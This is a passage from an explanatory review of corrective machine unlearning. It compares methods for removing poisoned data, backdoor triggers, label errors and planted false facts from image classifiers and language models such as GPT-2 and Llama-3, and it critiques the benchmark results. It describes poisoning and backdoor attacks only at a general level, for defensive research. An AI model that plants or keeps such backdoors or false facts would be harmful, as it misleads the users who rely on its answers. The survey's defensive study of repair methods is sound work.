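$$I_z=\frac{\langle g_z,\xi_z\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g_z\rVert_2},\qquad g_z=\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,(x,y)).$$

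The angle brackets mean that she multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the noise and adds up the results. The denominator puts all pictures on the same scale.

If the noise never influenced the model, it is independent of the gradient, and $I_z$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the model trained on the noisy picture, its loss tends to fall as the picture changes from the clean version to the noisy one, so the average of $I_z$ moves below zero. The tester can check the method by repeating the calculation with fresh noise.

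In one example with 750 marked CIFAR-10 pictures, fresh noise gave an average of 0.013, close to the expected zero. The stored noise gave −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 after noisy gradient descent, so the method removed about a third of the trace. The trace is very weak in any one picture, since chance alone produces values around 1, and a gradient pointing exactly along the noise would give about 55 (the square root of the 3,072 numbers in a picture). But the average of 750 values has a standard error of only about 0.037, so −0.234 is more than six standard errors from zero.

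One training run is enough because the tester drew the noise herself, so she knows in advance what distribution a clean model would produce and needs no shadow models to estimate it. She also gets hundreds of separate measurements of the same model from the marked pictures. A method can pass the loss test and fail this one because the loss test may be too weak to detect the sample's influence in the first place.

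A single run can show that a particular repaired model still carries a trace of the poisoned data, but it is weaker evidence about which method works best in general. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) makes this point with a search-ranking model that ten users train jointly, three of them malicious. It compares the common practice of training one model and unlearning it ten times with training ten models and unlearning each once. Using a single trained model showed limitations in all three of the paper's simulations of user behaviour.

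A more basic limitation of the Gaussian test for corrective unlearning is that the noise it detects is harmless. In Triantafillou and colleagues' terms, it tests untraining, and a developer who only wants correct answers could reasonably accept a model that fails it. She also couldn't use the test on a real attack, because the tester has to add the noise before training.

### What the methods removed

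The results for Gaussian poison on ResNet-18, with 1.5% of the pictures marked, include six of the eight methods:

| Method | Test accuracy | Marked pictures detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Continued training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk (last three layers, continued) | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk (last three layers, restarted) | 88.8% | 2.6% |
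| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3% | 1.5% |

Continued training had no effect on the trace, and gradient ascent removed a good part of it but ruined the classifier. Noisy gradient descent came closest to retraining. Its 1.5% is about 11 of the 750 pictures, and seven or eight would be expected by chance, so the remaining gap could be luck by this measure alone. The average of $I_z$ is more sensitive, and it still showed a clear trace in the example above.

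For GPT-2, Pawelczyk and colleagues added the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. With 2.5% of the reviews marked, the test detected 14.3% of them at a false positive rate of 10%. Noisy gradient descent reduced this to 11%, but accuracy was only 81.4%, compared with 88.5% for retraining. SCRUB reduced detection only to 13%, at an accuracy of 81.8%, and barely changed it when 1.5% of the reviews were marked, although Pawelczyk and colleagues describe SCRUB as doing well against this poison.

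Continued training and the two methods that change only the last layers removed little or none of the targeted poison. Gradient ascent removed some of it from ResNet-18 but lowered the model's accuracy by well over ten points.

Unlearning worked best on indiscriminate poison. With 2.5% of the training pictures poisoned, the network's accuracy was 69.62%. Continued training on the clean data raised it to 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy. SCRUB reached 84.15%, recovering about 74%. The paper says that SCRUB "completely fails" here, but its own results table contradicts this. CFk and EUk made the damage worse.

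These percentages depend on the figure for retraining, which is somewhat uncertain. A fully retrained model should give a single figure, but the one in the results table changes with the number of unlearning epochs, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the retrained models received only as many epochs as the unlearning methods did. If so, a short retraining run would have beaten both continued training and SCRUB with the same amount of compute, and a developer would have little reason to use either method.

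Continued training probably works so much better on indiscriminate poison because that poison makes the network misclassify many clean training pictures, and training on those mistakes helps correct the damage. With targeted or Gaussian poison, the network already classifies the clean pictures well, so further training on them provides almost no information about what needs fixing.

### Two explanations for the failures

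Pawelczyk and colleagues proposed two reasons why poison is harder to unlearn than ordinary data. They tested both on models much simpler than a deep network.

Their first hypothesis is that poisoned samples move the model's weights further than the same number of clean samples would, so an unlearning method with a limited budget can't fully reverse the change. To test this, they used logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights, on features from a trained ResNet-18 and compared the effect of 384 poisoned samples with that of 384 random clean ones. In their second experiment, they had to remove 3,200 clean samples to shift the model as far as 1,000 poisoned samples did, which suggests how large the difference is.

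The second hypothesis is that clean data can't undo the poison's shift in the weights, however long training continues, because the gradients from clean data are perpendicular to that shift. To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a linear regression on synthetic data with indiscriminate poison, and measured the angle between the gradients from clean samples and the shift that would restore the clean model. The two were close to perpendicular.

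This result owes a good deal to how they built the data. In linear regression, with prediction $\langle\theta,x\rangle$ and squared error, the gradient from one sample is a multiple of

$$(\langle\theta,x\rangle-y)\,x,$$

so each clean sample can move the weights only along its own input $x$. The synthetic inputs had 1,000 coordinates, but nearly all of their variation was in the first 50. The other 950 had a ten-thousandth of the variance. Clean samples can therefore hardly move 950 of the 1,000 weights, and any poison that changed those weights would look perpendicular. Real pictures also vary much more in some directions than in others, so the idea is plausible for them, but the experiment doesn't show how far it holds in a deep network.

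The hypothesis also fits the image results awkwardly. The experiment used indiscriminate poison, the kind that continued training repaired best in ResNet-18. This may not contradict the hypothesis, because a network can regain its accuracy without its weights returning to where retraining would have put them. But if ordinary inputs hardly vary in some direction, shifting the weights in that direction hardly changes the predictions on those inputs. The hypothesis therefore explains a backdoor, which acts only on inputs with the trigger, better than it explains a general loss of accuracy.

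A bigger budget should help if distance is the problem. If direction is the problem, more training on clean data won't help much, and the method has to use the poisoned samples themselves. The experiments varied the budget only within the 10% limit. EUk, for example, left 2.5% to 2.6% of the Gaussian-marked pictures detectable whether it ran for six, eight or ten epochs. This is weak evidence against the distance hypothesis, because EUk can't change the earlier layers.

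### Label flips and backdoors in MUBox

Li and colleagues also gave their methods every poisoned sample, but they used cruder attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For the backdoor, they put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and relabelled them as class zero. For label flipping, they paired the ten classes and swapped labels within each pair, changing 2,500 or 5,000 images in total.

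Nearly all the methods removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high, with five exceptions. One, L-CODEC, made the network assign everything to class zero. The other four came from a 2023 unlearning competition, and one of these kept its clean accuracy but still had an attack success rate of 35%.

Li and colleagues include images of class zero when they calculate attack success, so even the retrained network scores about 10%, the same as random guessing. The bad-teacher method can therefore pass just by making the network's predictions on the patched images random.

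The methods had more trouble with flipped labels. Several brought test accuracy back to normal, but the network still gave the flipped training pictures their false labels. Schoepf and colleagues found the same split between new inputs and memorised errors. SCRUB was among the more effective methods with both 2,500 and 5,000 flipped labels, but the ranking of some others changed with the amount of poison. ℓ1-sparsity, which trains on the clean data while pushing weights towards zero, failed to remove the false labels when there were 2,500 of them, but Li and colleagues judged it the best method at 5,000. They don't explain the reversal, which means that results at one poisoning level aren't enough for a developer to choose a method.

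### Why the benchmarks seem to disagree

Differences in experimental conditions explain much of the apparent disagreement between the abstracts. Read alone, the abstracts could suggest that SSD can remove poison when given a small sample of the poisoned data, that no method can remove it even when given all of that data, or that the result depends on the attack.

| | Goel and colleagues | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
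|---|---|---|---|
| Identified fraction | 0.1 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Poison in images | small white patch, swapped labels | targeted, indiscriminate, Gaussian | larger patch, swapped labels |
| False labels on the poisoned images | yes | no | yes |
| Share of CIFAR-10 corrupted | 0.2% to 10% | 1.5% to 2.5% | 5% or 10% |
| Computation for unlearning | a quarter of the original training steps for fine-tuning and SCRUB | at most a tenth of the original | each method's published settings |

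The kind of poison seems to matter most. In both patch experiments, every poisoned picture has the same visible feature and the same false label. Pawelczyk and colleagues chose the targeted and indiscriminate attacks that Goel and colleagues had left out. A complete list of subtly altered, correctly labelled pictures may give a method less information about the damage than 50 pictures with a white patch.

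Pawelczyk and colleagues similarly attribute SSD's failure to their attacks being more adversarial than earlier ones. But the SSD results they cite come from Gaussian poison, which is only random noise. A better explanation is that each poisoned image has its own noise pattern. SSD works only if the corruption sits in a few weights, and there is no reason to expect hundreds of unrelated patterns to share the same few. In Schoepf and colleagues' terms, this poison has very low regularity.

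Their tuning of SSD is also hard to judge. Under the formula in their paper, a higher threshold makes SSD shrink fewer weights, but they write in the caption of their tuning graph that a higher value makes it shrink more. The threshold in the graph runs from 0 to 0.1, whereas the SSD settings described earlier had a threshold of 10. They report that no setting worked, which may well be true, but the graph alone doesn't show that they covered the useful range.

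The other large difference is how much computation the tests allow, which is partly a matter of choice. A developer with a complete list would simply retrain if the compute budget were 100%, while only methods like SSD can finish within 1%. The 10% limit in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests is reasonable for a large model, but Goel and colleagues' benchmark gave fine-tuning 25%. Neither paper ran the other's attacks, so it is unclear how much of the failure on targeted poison would disappear with a larger budget.

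The same method's running time can vary widely between benchmarks. The bad-teacher method took 0.4% of retraining time in MUBox, about a quarter of the original training time in the REM experiments and two thirds of retraining time in Goel and colleagues' benchmark. Li and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper unchanged, and running times ranged from less than 0.01% of retraining time to more than eight times retraining time. One method also needed 428 gigabytes of updates saved during the original training, which a developer can't produce afterwards.

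Later papers sometimes overgeneralise from these experiments. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* cites Pawelczyk and colleagues for the claim that unlearning methods fail under "large-scale poisoning", but they poisoned at most 2.5% of the data in their image tests. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data with a visible patch, and most of the methods they tested stopped the attack.

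## Correction with proxy samples, a few visible errors or a small trusted set

SSD, SCRUB, Potion and REM all start from corrupted training samples that have already been identified. Developers often have less to work with. A company may have bought its classifier from a supplier that has since deleted the training images, or may first learn of a backdoor when a customer reports a wrong answer. Several newer methods use other information, such as knowledge of what the corruption looks like or a single mistake by the trained model.

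### Look-alike samples and no training data

In November 2025, Mozafari and colleagues released CUTS (Corrective Unlearning in Task Space), for developers who have a damaged model but none of its training data. The developer has to know what kind of corruption affected the model. She then builds a proxy set by collecting new pictures of the same general sort and corrupting them herself, for example by adding the white patch and labelling them class zero, or by giving them random labels.

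CUTS first makes the model worse. It briefly fine-tunes the damaged model, whose weights are $\theta_{mix}$, on the proxy set, which gives new weights $\theta_{proxy}$. The difference between the two shows which way the weights move when the network learns more of the corruption. CUTS then moves them the other way:

$$\tau=\theta_{proxy}-\theta_{mix},\qquad \theta_u=\theta_{mix}-c\,\tau.$$

If fine-tuning on the proxies raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52 and $c$ is 1.5, that weight is 0.47 in the repaired model. The developer tries values of $c$ from 0.05 to 4. For backdoors, the developer chooses one by attack success on the proxies, and for label errors, by whether neighbouring pictures get the same class.

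The method comes from task arithmetic, in which Ilharco and colleagues (2023) added such weight differences to a model to give it new skills and subtracted them to partly remove existing ones. Mozafari and colleagues treat the corruption as one more skill. This is less obvious for random label errors than for a backdoor, where the proxies carry the same patch as the lost training data, because the wrong labels on the proxies are unrelated to the ones the model memorised. They argue that fitting any random labels moves the weights in roughly the same direction. To support this, they gave the same pictures two different sets of random labels and found that the resulting directions were similar.

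They also compared the CUTS direction with the direction the weights take when the model trains on correctly labelled pictures. For label errors, the two pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.1 for random flips and down to −0.45 for flips between particular classes. Subtracting the corruption is therefore a little like training on clean data. For backdoors, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, and fine-tuning CLIP on clean pictures left the attack success rate at 100%. These results, from deep networks, fit Pawelczyk and colleagues' hypothesis that clean data can't undo a poison's shift in the weights. The near-perpendicular directions are weak evidence, though, because two unrelated directions among millions of weights are almost always close to perpendicular.

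For the main tests, Mozafari and colleagues set aside 2% of each training set, about 1,000 images for CIFAR-10, and corrupted all of these samples to serve as proxies. The results depend heavily on how much the network had learned before it was trained on the corrupted data. The backdoor score below is clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

| Network | Share of lost accuracy recovered, label errors | Backdoor score, CUTS | Backdoor score, Potion |
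|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.4% | 90.3 | 54.5 |
| DINOv3, another large pretrained model | 73.5% | 88.6 | 55.8 |
| Vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet | 29.1% | 78.0 | 57.4 |
| Small networks trained from scratch | 27.5% | 69.3 | 66.4 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that CUTS beats Potion in every row. But in the last row, Potion did better in seven of the nine tests. CUTS has the higher average because Potion collapsed in the other two, which used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, CUTS removed the backdoor from a ResNet-18 but lowered its clean accuracy from 89.9% to 62.2%, while Potion kept it at 84.8%. Most corrective unlearning benchmarks use small networks trained from scratch, so the strong CLIP results are weak evidence of how CUTS would rank in them.

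Correct labels still help when the noise is heavy. With 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong, CUTS raised CLIP's accuracy from 24.9% to 64.9%, but fine-tuning on the same small set of pictures with their true labels raised it to 74.3%.

The proxies in these tests were close to ideal, since they came from the same dataset as the training pictures and went through the same corruption. Making the proxy set five times as large changed recovery little, from 86.5% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, and from 61.1% to 63.3% on CIFAR-100. Only the Clothing1M test used mismatched proxies, which had random labels, while the real errors in that dataset probably involve similar garments. There CUTS gained only about half as much as fine-tuning on clean labels. No run used better-matched proxies, so it is unknown how much of that shortfall the mismatch caused.

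Every backdoor test used the exact trigger, so none covered the case where a company puts the patch in the wrong corner or gets its size wrong.

Mozafari and colleagues mention an even simpler repair for label errors in pretrained models. If the developer still has the weights from before the model was trained on the corrupted data, she can try points on the straight line between those weights and the final ones. Moving towards the final weights, the model fits the correctly labelled pictures first and the wrong labels later, so accuracy on new pictures rises and then falls. She needs a validation set with reasonably good labels to find the peak.

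### One wrong answer and the full training set

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind MUBox) starts from a mistake the finished model makes. The developer has the whole training set but hasn't identified any bad samples in it. She knows only that the model gave a wrong answer to some picture, perhaps because a user complained. KARMA did much the same for spam filters in 2018, but it had to compute a new model for each group of samples it tried.

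Δ-Influence avoids that cost with influence functions. An influence function estimates how the loss on one test picture would change if one training sample counted slightly more during training. Let $z_t$ be the test picture together with the model's wrong answer, and $z_i$ a training sample. The influence is

$$I(z_i,z_t)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_t)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z_i),$$

where $\nabla_\theta\,\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that the training sample pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Li and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign, but the behaviour they report fits this version. For a deep network $H$ is far too large to invert, so they use an approximation called EK-FAC.

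Picking the samples with the highest influence works badly. For a patch backdoor in CIFAR-10, EK-FAC found 67.1% of the poisoned images, but only 2.8% of the images it flagged were poisoned. Δ-Influence instead measures how influence changes when the link between the poison and the wrong answer is broken. It gives the test image a random label, alters the image by blurring, rotating or recolouring it, and recalculates every training sample's influence. The influence drops sharply for poisoned samples and usually changes little for clean ones. Because some clean samples' influence also drops by chance, the method repeats the procedure with several alterations and flags a sample only if its influence drops in nearly all of them.

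Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 with three attacks. Two used false labels, one with a small patch and the other with an invisible pattern spread over the whole picture. The third was Witches' Brew, a targeted attack with correct labels, which Pawelczyk and colleagues had also used. The last column is calculated from Li and colleagues' averages.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned pictures | Share of poison found | Share of flagged pictures that were poisoned | Clean pictures flagged, roughly |
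|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,300 |
| CIFAR-10, invisible pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | 3,300 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 600 |
| CIFAR-100, invisible pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | 4,200 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,600 |

After retraining without the flagged pictures, attack success was below 5% in all six cases. None of the five rival detection methods achieved this in more than three. The flagged pictures include a few thousand good ones, but removing them only slightly reduces a CIFAR network's accuracy. In the Witches' Brew test on CIFAR-10, the retrained network's accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 92.2% for a network trained with only poisoned pictures removed.

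Witches' Brew failed after the method found and removed only 97 of the 500 poisoned pictures, along with some 2,800 clean ones. Li and colleagues explain that the attack depends on only a few of the poisoned pictures. When they removed the other 403 instead, it still succeeded every time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second removal took out no clean pictures. The method had flagged the 2,800 clean pictures as supporting the same wrong answer, so losing them may have helped to break the attack. A run that removed only those pictures would show whether it did.

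Li and colleagues chose their detection thresholds by accuracy and false positives on a validation set, which requires already knowing which samples are poisoned. A developer with one customer complaint couldn't tune the method this way. The advantage this gave Li and colleagues may be small, since they report that a threshold of zero is usually a good start.

The false positives change which unlearning method is best. SSD did best on backdoors in Goel and colleagues' benchmark, where every identified sample was truly corrupted. With the samples that Δ-Influence flags, retraining and fine-tuning did best. SSD and SCRUB also removed the poison, but accuracy fell sharply because both unlearn every flagged picture, and most of those were clean. The bad teacher method failed again. A developer who has found nearly all of the poison, along with a lot of clean data, should leave all the flagged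 data out of training. A developer with a small, reliable sample of the poison needs a method that generalises from it.

The search is more precise when it starts from more wrong answers. On Imagenette with a patch backdoor, 49.0% of the flagged pictures were poisoned when the search started from one wrong answer, and 67.2% when it started from ten. In the Imagenette test with Witches' Brew, detection took about half an hour on one data-centre graphics card. According to a revised version of the paper, influence-based methods such as IF-Guide (Coalson and colleagues, 2025), which aims to reduce toxic output from language models, usually rely on a larger set of identified examples.

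### Can the identified samples reveal the rest?

A low identified fraction matters little when the rest of the poison is this easy to find. But Goel and colleagues' learning-theory bounds suggest that the identified samples may not be enough when there are few of them, the data has many dimensions and the corruption is hard to detect.

A developer may need on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labelled examples in the worst case to learn a detector with error rate $\varepsilon$, according to a textbook bound. Here $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how many different rules the detector could express. For a simple linear rule on a picture with 3,072 numbers, $d$ is 3,073. If 1% of pictures are corrupted, a detector that labels every picture clean has an error rate of 0.01, so a useful one needs a lower rate. By this bound, that could take more than 300,000 examples, but the company has only 5,000 inspected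 pictures, of which 50 are bad.

The bound applies to a learner that must be able to handle any linear rule. If the 50 bad pictures all have the same white patch in the same corner, the staff can write a much simpler rule by hand and search for the patch. If the label errors are random, the 50 that the staff have found contain no information about which other labels are wrong, however many examples there are and however simple the pictures. But disagreement with the correct labels on similar pictures can reveal these errors, and a developer can look for it without having identified any errors.

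Δ-Influence found every picture with the invisible pattern, starting from a single example in 3,072 dimensions. This doesn't refute the theory, because worst-case bounds allow some corruptions to be easy to find. The search also starts from a wrong answer by the finished model, so the developer knows what harm to look for. Goel and colleagues instead ask what she can learn from corrupted training samples.

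Li and colleagues tested something close to that question with Witches' Brew, starting the search from a known poisoned training picture instead of the misclassified test picture. On CIFAR-10 the method found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time. On CIFAR-100 it found 84.0%, and the attack never worked. They say the search can also start from a training picture for the two triggers, because the same pattern appears in training and in use.

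Δ-Influence shows that developers can sometimes find poison in practice, even though the bounds still hold. Harmful poison has to change what the model does, and the developer can use that change to trace it, which isn't possible when searching the data for arbitrary oddities. Even an imperfect search would help, because staff could check the flagged pictures by hand. In the CIFAR-10 patch test, the flagged set held about 2,800 pictures, and about one in six was bad, compared with one in a hundred in the full dataset.

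### A small trusted set for label errors

Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *SAP*, use disagreement with the rest of the data to repair label errors. Their method, Scaled Activation Projection, needs a small set of training samples whose labels are probably right. No person has to check these labels, because the method selects the 1,000 training samples on which the damaged model has the lowest loss, on the theory that correct labels are easier for a network to fit than wrong ones.

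SAP passes these trusted pictures through the network and records the inputs that reach each layer. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions $u_j$ in which those inputs vary, and the share $v_j$ of the variation that each direction accounts for. SAP keeps the directions that the trusted pictures use and damps the others:

$$P=\sum_j \lambda_j\,u_j u_j^{\top},\qquad \lambda_j=\frac{s\,v_j}{(s-1)\,v_j+1},\qquad \hat W=W P^{\top}.$$

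$W$ and $\hat W$ are the layer's weights before and after the repair, and a larger $s$ means gentler damping. Kodge and colleagues found that $s=30{,}000$ worked well throughout their tests with artificial noise. At that value, a direction with 0.1% of the variation keeps 97% of its strength, and one with a millionth of the variation keeps 3%. The repair therefore weakens only directions that the trusted pictures hardly use, which is where the network is supposed to have stored its exceptions.

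With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, SAP raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.47% to 85.49%. Retraining on only the correctly labelled pictures gave 92.45%, so SAP recovered a little under half of the loss. Fine-tuning on 5,000 pictures known to be correct reached nearly the same accuracy, 85.16%, but requires people to check 5,000 labels. Over eight CIFAR-100 tests, SAP raised average accuracy by 1.7 points, from 61.47% to 63.18%, about a fifth of what retraining would recover. In the test where 10% of the labels were wrong and some mistakes were more common than others, SAP did not improve accuracy (72.98% before, 72.92% after).

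SCRUB came close, with an average of 62.79% on CIFAR-100, and it improved when Kodge and colleagues gave it more samples. But tuning SCRUB took about 675 trials, compared with 16 for SAP. Kodge and colleagues added the noise before splitting off the validation set, so they tuned SAP on partly wrong labels, as a real developer would have to. On naturally mislabelled data, SAP gained 2.16 and 2.31 points with two networks on Clothing1M and 0.92 points on a set of web images.

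The trusted set seems to matter more than its size suggests. Mozafari and colleagues tried SAP without the training data, using clean images the model had never seen, and SAP did much worse on pretrained networks. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were flipped between particular classes, SAP raised CLIP's accuracy from 60.5% to 61.5%, while simple fine-tuning on the same clean images raised it to 82.8%. They suspect that SAP depends on low-loss training samples, which a developer can't select once the training data is gone.

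The same selection rule is a reason not to use SAP on backdoors. A white patch is very easy to learn, so the model may well have its lowest losses on the poisoned pictures, which would then enter the trusted set. Kodge and colleagues tested SAP only on label errors.

### Bad samples that are already gone

A developer may also have deleted the bad samples before repairing the model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* presents RELOAD, a method for this situation. The motive is privacy, since a company that must keep a person's data to unlearn it leaves that data exposed until the unlearning is done.

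RELOAD relies on the fact that the gradient of a summed loss is the sum of the gradients for the individual samples. If the developer saved the gradient for the full training set at the end of training, she can recover the missing part by subtraction:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S_f)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S_{tr})-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(S_{tr}\setminus S_f).$$

RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on the deleted samples, resets the weights it links most closely to them, and fine-tunes on the retain set. For each weight, it divides the size of the deleted samples' gradient by the size of the full gradient. It resets the weights with the lowest ratios, on the grounds that a small gradient means the weight already fits those samples well. SSD makes a similar comparison but shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. It is surprising that both rules work, even though the two methods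 use different averages.

Someone therefore still has to find and remove corrupted samples before using RELOAD, even though it is "forget set-free". If no bad samples had been removed, the two gradients would be equal and RELOAD would have no difference to use. It also needs the entire retain set and a saved gradient with one number for every weight, which most existing models don't come with.

The corrective experiment on CIFAR-10 used 100 poisoned training images. RELOAD achieved high corrected accuracy whatever fraction of them the developer had identified, even at 0.1, or ten images. The other methods often performed poorly at low fractions. On CIFAR-100, however, the bad teacher method corrected more than RELOAD, though it used much more compute.

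The experiments gave the developer extra help by putting corrected versions of the identified samples back into the training data instead of just deleting them. The subtraction then gives the difference between the corrupted and corrected versions of each picture, which isolates the corruption far better than the corrupted version alone. It is also unclear why the backdoor didn't return, since the final fine-tuning still includes 90 poisoned pictures at an identified fraction of 0.1. A test with plain deletion would make the results easier to compare with Goel and colleagues' benchmark.

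### False connections in a graph

All of these methods look for bad samples, but in a graph the corruption can be a false edge between two correct nodes. In Kolipaka and colleagues' work on graph neural networks, the corrupted set consists of either manipulated nodes or added false edges. Suppose a fraud detector classifies bank accounts partly by who sends money to whom. An attacker could fake a few transfers between his account and respectable ones. Every account record would still be correct, so checking the records one at a time would not reveal the attack.

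Kolipaka and colleagues assume that the developer knows whether the problem is in the nodes or the edges, but not what the attacker did. The developer also needs some identified corrupted examples, which they say must be representative of the whole corrupted set for unlearning to be feasible. Their method can work from a small identified subset, but it still needs one, whereas the four image methods use another kind of information instead. The next table compares those four methods.

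| Method | What the developer needs | Tested on | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTS | the model, the type of corruption (for a backdoor, the exact trigger) and about 1,000 look-alike samples | label errors, patch backdoors | clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 62.2% when it removed a backdoor from a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 |
| Δ-Influence | the model, the full training set and at least one wrong answer | patch, invisible pattern, Witches' Brew | found 19.4% of the Witches' Brew poison in CIFAR-10, and about 97% of the pictures it flagged were clean |
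| SAP | the model and the training set, from which it picks 1,000 low-loss samples | label errors | no gain on CIFAR-100 with 10% uneven label noise |
| RELOAD | the model, the retain set, a saved gradient and, in the corrective tests, repaired copies of the identified samples | planted corruptions from Goel and colleagues' benchmark | corrected less than the bad teacher on poisoned CIFAR-100 |

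## Language models: backdoors, false facts and restored knowledge

Repairing a language model can go wrong in more ways than repairing the image classifiers in the earlier benchmarks, because a language model writes its answer word by word instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. If training has taught the model a false birthplace for someone, the repaired model might give the true one, invent another or write nonsense. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoided this problem in their GPT-2 tests by using the model only to sort film reviews into two classes. The studies below use models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Only one of them, RapidUn, gives the method a small part of a known corrupted set.

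### When a wrong answer counts as success

Researchers often test language-model unlearning on two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and WMDP. For TOFU, they fine-tune a model on facts about 200 fictional authors and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. WMDP covers expert knowledge of biology and computer security that models learn in pretraining and that could help someone do harm. A method succeeds on WMDP if it lowers accuracy on the four-option questions towards 25%, the level of guessing, while the model still does well on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

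In both cases the information to remove is accurate (in TOFU, accurate within an invented world), so a wrong or empty answer counts as success. That makes sense for weapons knowledge, but correction requires restoring the right answer. If a model says that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States and after unlearning says Kenya, it has forgotten the false fact but still gives a wrong answer.

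*Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) added a recovery score to TOFU. GPT-4o compares each answer with the original fact, some wrong answers, and the answer of a model that never trained on the fictional author in question. Forgetting only requires that the original fact is not the closest match, while recovery requires a match with that model's answer. Because the author is fictional, the model can only guess, so recovery on TOFU means reproducing a guess.

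Even benchmarks about misinformation can reward forgetting alone. *OFFSIDE* (2025) takes models that read both images and text and fine-tunes them on transfer rumours about 80 football players. It then tries to remove the rumours, and teaches the corrected facts in a separate step afterwards. In the main setting, eight of the 14 questions about each rumour image concern true details such as the player's height, and forgetting those also counts as success. The scoring also rewards methods that push the model's score below its original level. On the rumour images, the larger model's "factuality score", which here rises when the model reproduces its training answers, was 3.67 before it was trained on the rumours and 9.86 afterwards. One method brought it down to 0.57, which the benchmark treats as better than a return to 3.67.

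### Putting false facts in and getting the old ones back

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) built *RESTOR*, a benchmark that does require the right answer. They collected 1,051 facts about 50 people from Wikidata. Llama-3 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, got about 66% of them right. They then had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages, each with five false facts about one of the people, and continued Llama-3's pretraining on these passages.

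Training used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns small matrices to add to them. The unlearning methods changed these same matrices. Their input was all the corrupted passages, so the identified fraction was 1, and some ordinary web text as retain data. The retain data did not include the correct facts about the 50 people.

The paper uses Mandela's place of birth as an example. The tester first shows the model the birthplaces of five other people, to indicate the kind of answer expected, and then asks about Mandela. The model answers three times, and GPT-3.5 judges whether most of the answers are close enough to the truth.

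- **Clean:** the model says South Africa.
- **Corrupted:** after training on passages that put his birth in the United States, it says the United States.
- **Unlearned:** it may go back to South Africa, stay with the United States, or name a third country.

The next table shows how often each outcome occurred on questions that the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong. The passages here mixed the five false facts with 20 true ones about unrelated subjects such as countries. Gradient ascent and NPO, a gentler variant, train the model away from the corrupted passages. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on those passages away from the corrupted model's predictions.

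| Method | Right answer returns | New wrong answer | False answer stays | Score if forgetting were enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.40% | 20.21% | 6.38% | 93.61% |
| KL | 39.23% | 49.72% | 11.05% | 88.95% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28% | 66.31% | 12.41% | 87.59% |

The three methods score within about six points of each other if a benchmark measures only forgetting, but they are 52 points apart if it measures how often the model gives the right answer. Gradient ascent also caused errors on 32% of the questions that the corrupted model still answered correctly, compared with less than 4% for NPO.

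Rezaei and colleagues checked the model's confidence as well. For an answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), they calculated

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the question. Dividing by $T$ keeps long answers from looking unlikely merely because they are long. Both gradient ascent and NPO lowered this value for the false answers. Gradient ascent shifted the probability to other plausible answers, whereas NPO gave it back to the original ones. NPO had no source of correct facts, so the right answers must still have been in the model, and it probably only had to weaken the false answer enough for the old one to win again.

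### How far the NPO result reaches

The comparison depends on how the false facts reached the model and on what the developer identifies. These are accuracies on the questions about the affected people, in percent:

| Corruption | Clean | Corrupted | Gradient ascent | KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false facts only | 65.8 | 61.5 | 49.3 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| false facts mixed with 20 true ones | 65.8 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 42.0 | 63.4 |
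| the same mix, but unlearning on passages with only the false facts | 65.8 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 57.7 | 60.5 |
| 20 true facts per passage, written with different prompts | 65.8 | 39.8 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 62.1 |
| names swapped in Wikipedia passages | 67.3 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 28.4 | 31.2 |

Surprisingly, the false facts did more damage when true ones surrounded them. The true facts also made the repair harder for the two weaker methods, gradient ascent and KL. A true sentence in a flagged document acts like a clean picture flagged by mistake, because the method pushes the model away from it too. Gradient ascent and KL did much better when they received only the false facts, while NPO did slightly worse. A developer using either of the weaker methods would therefore benefit from locating the false sentences in a document.

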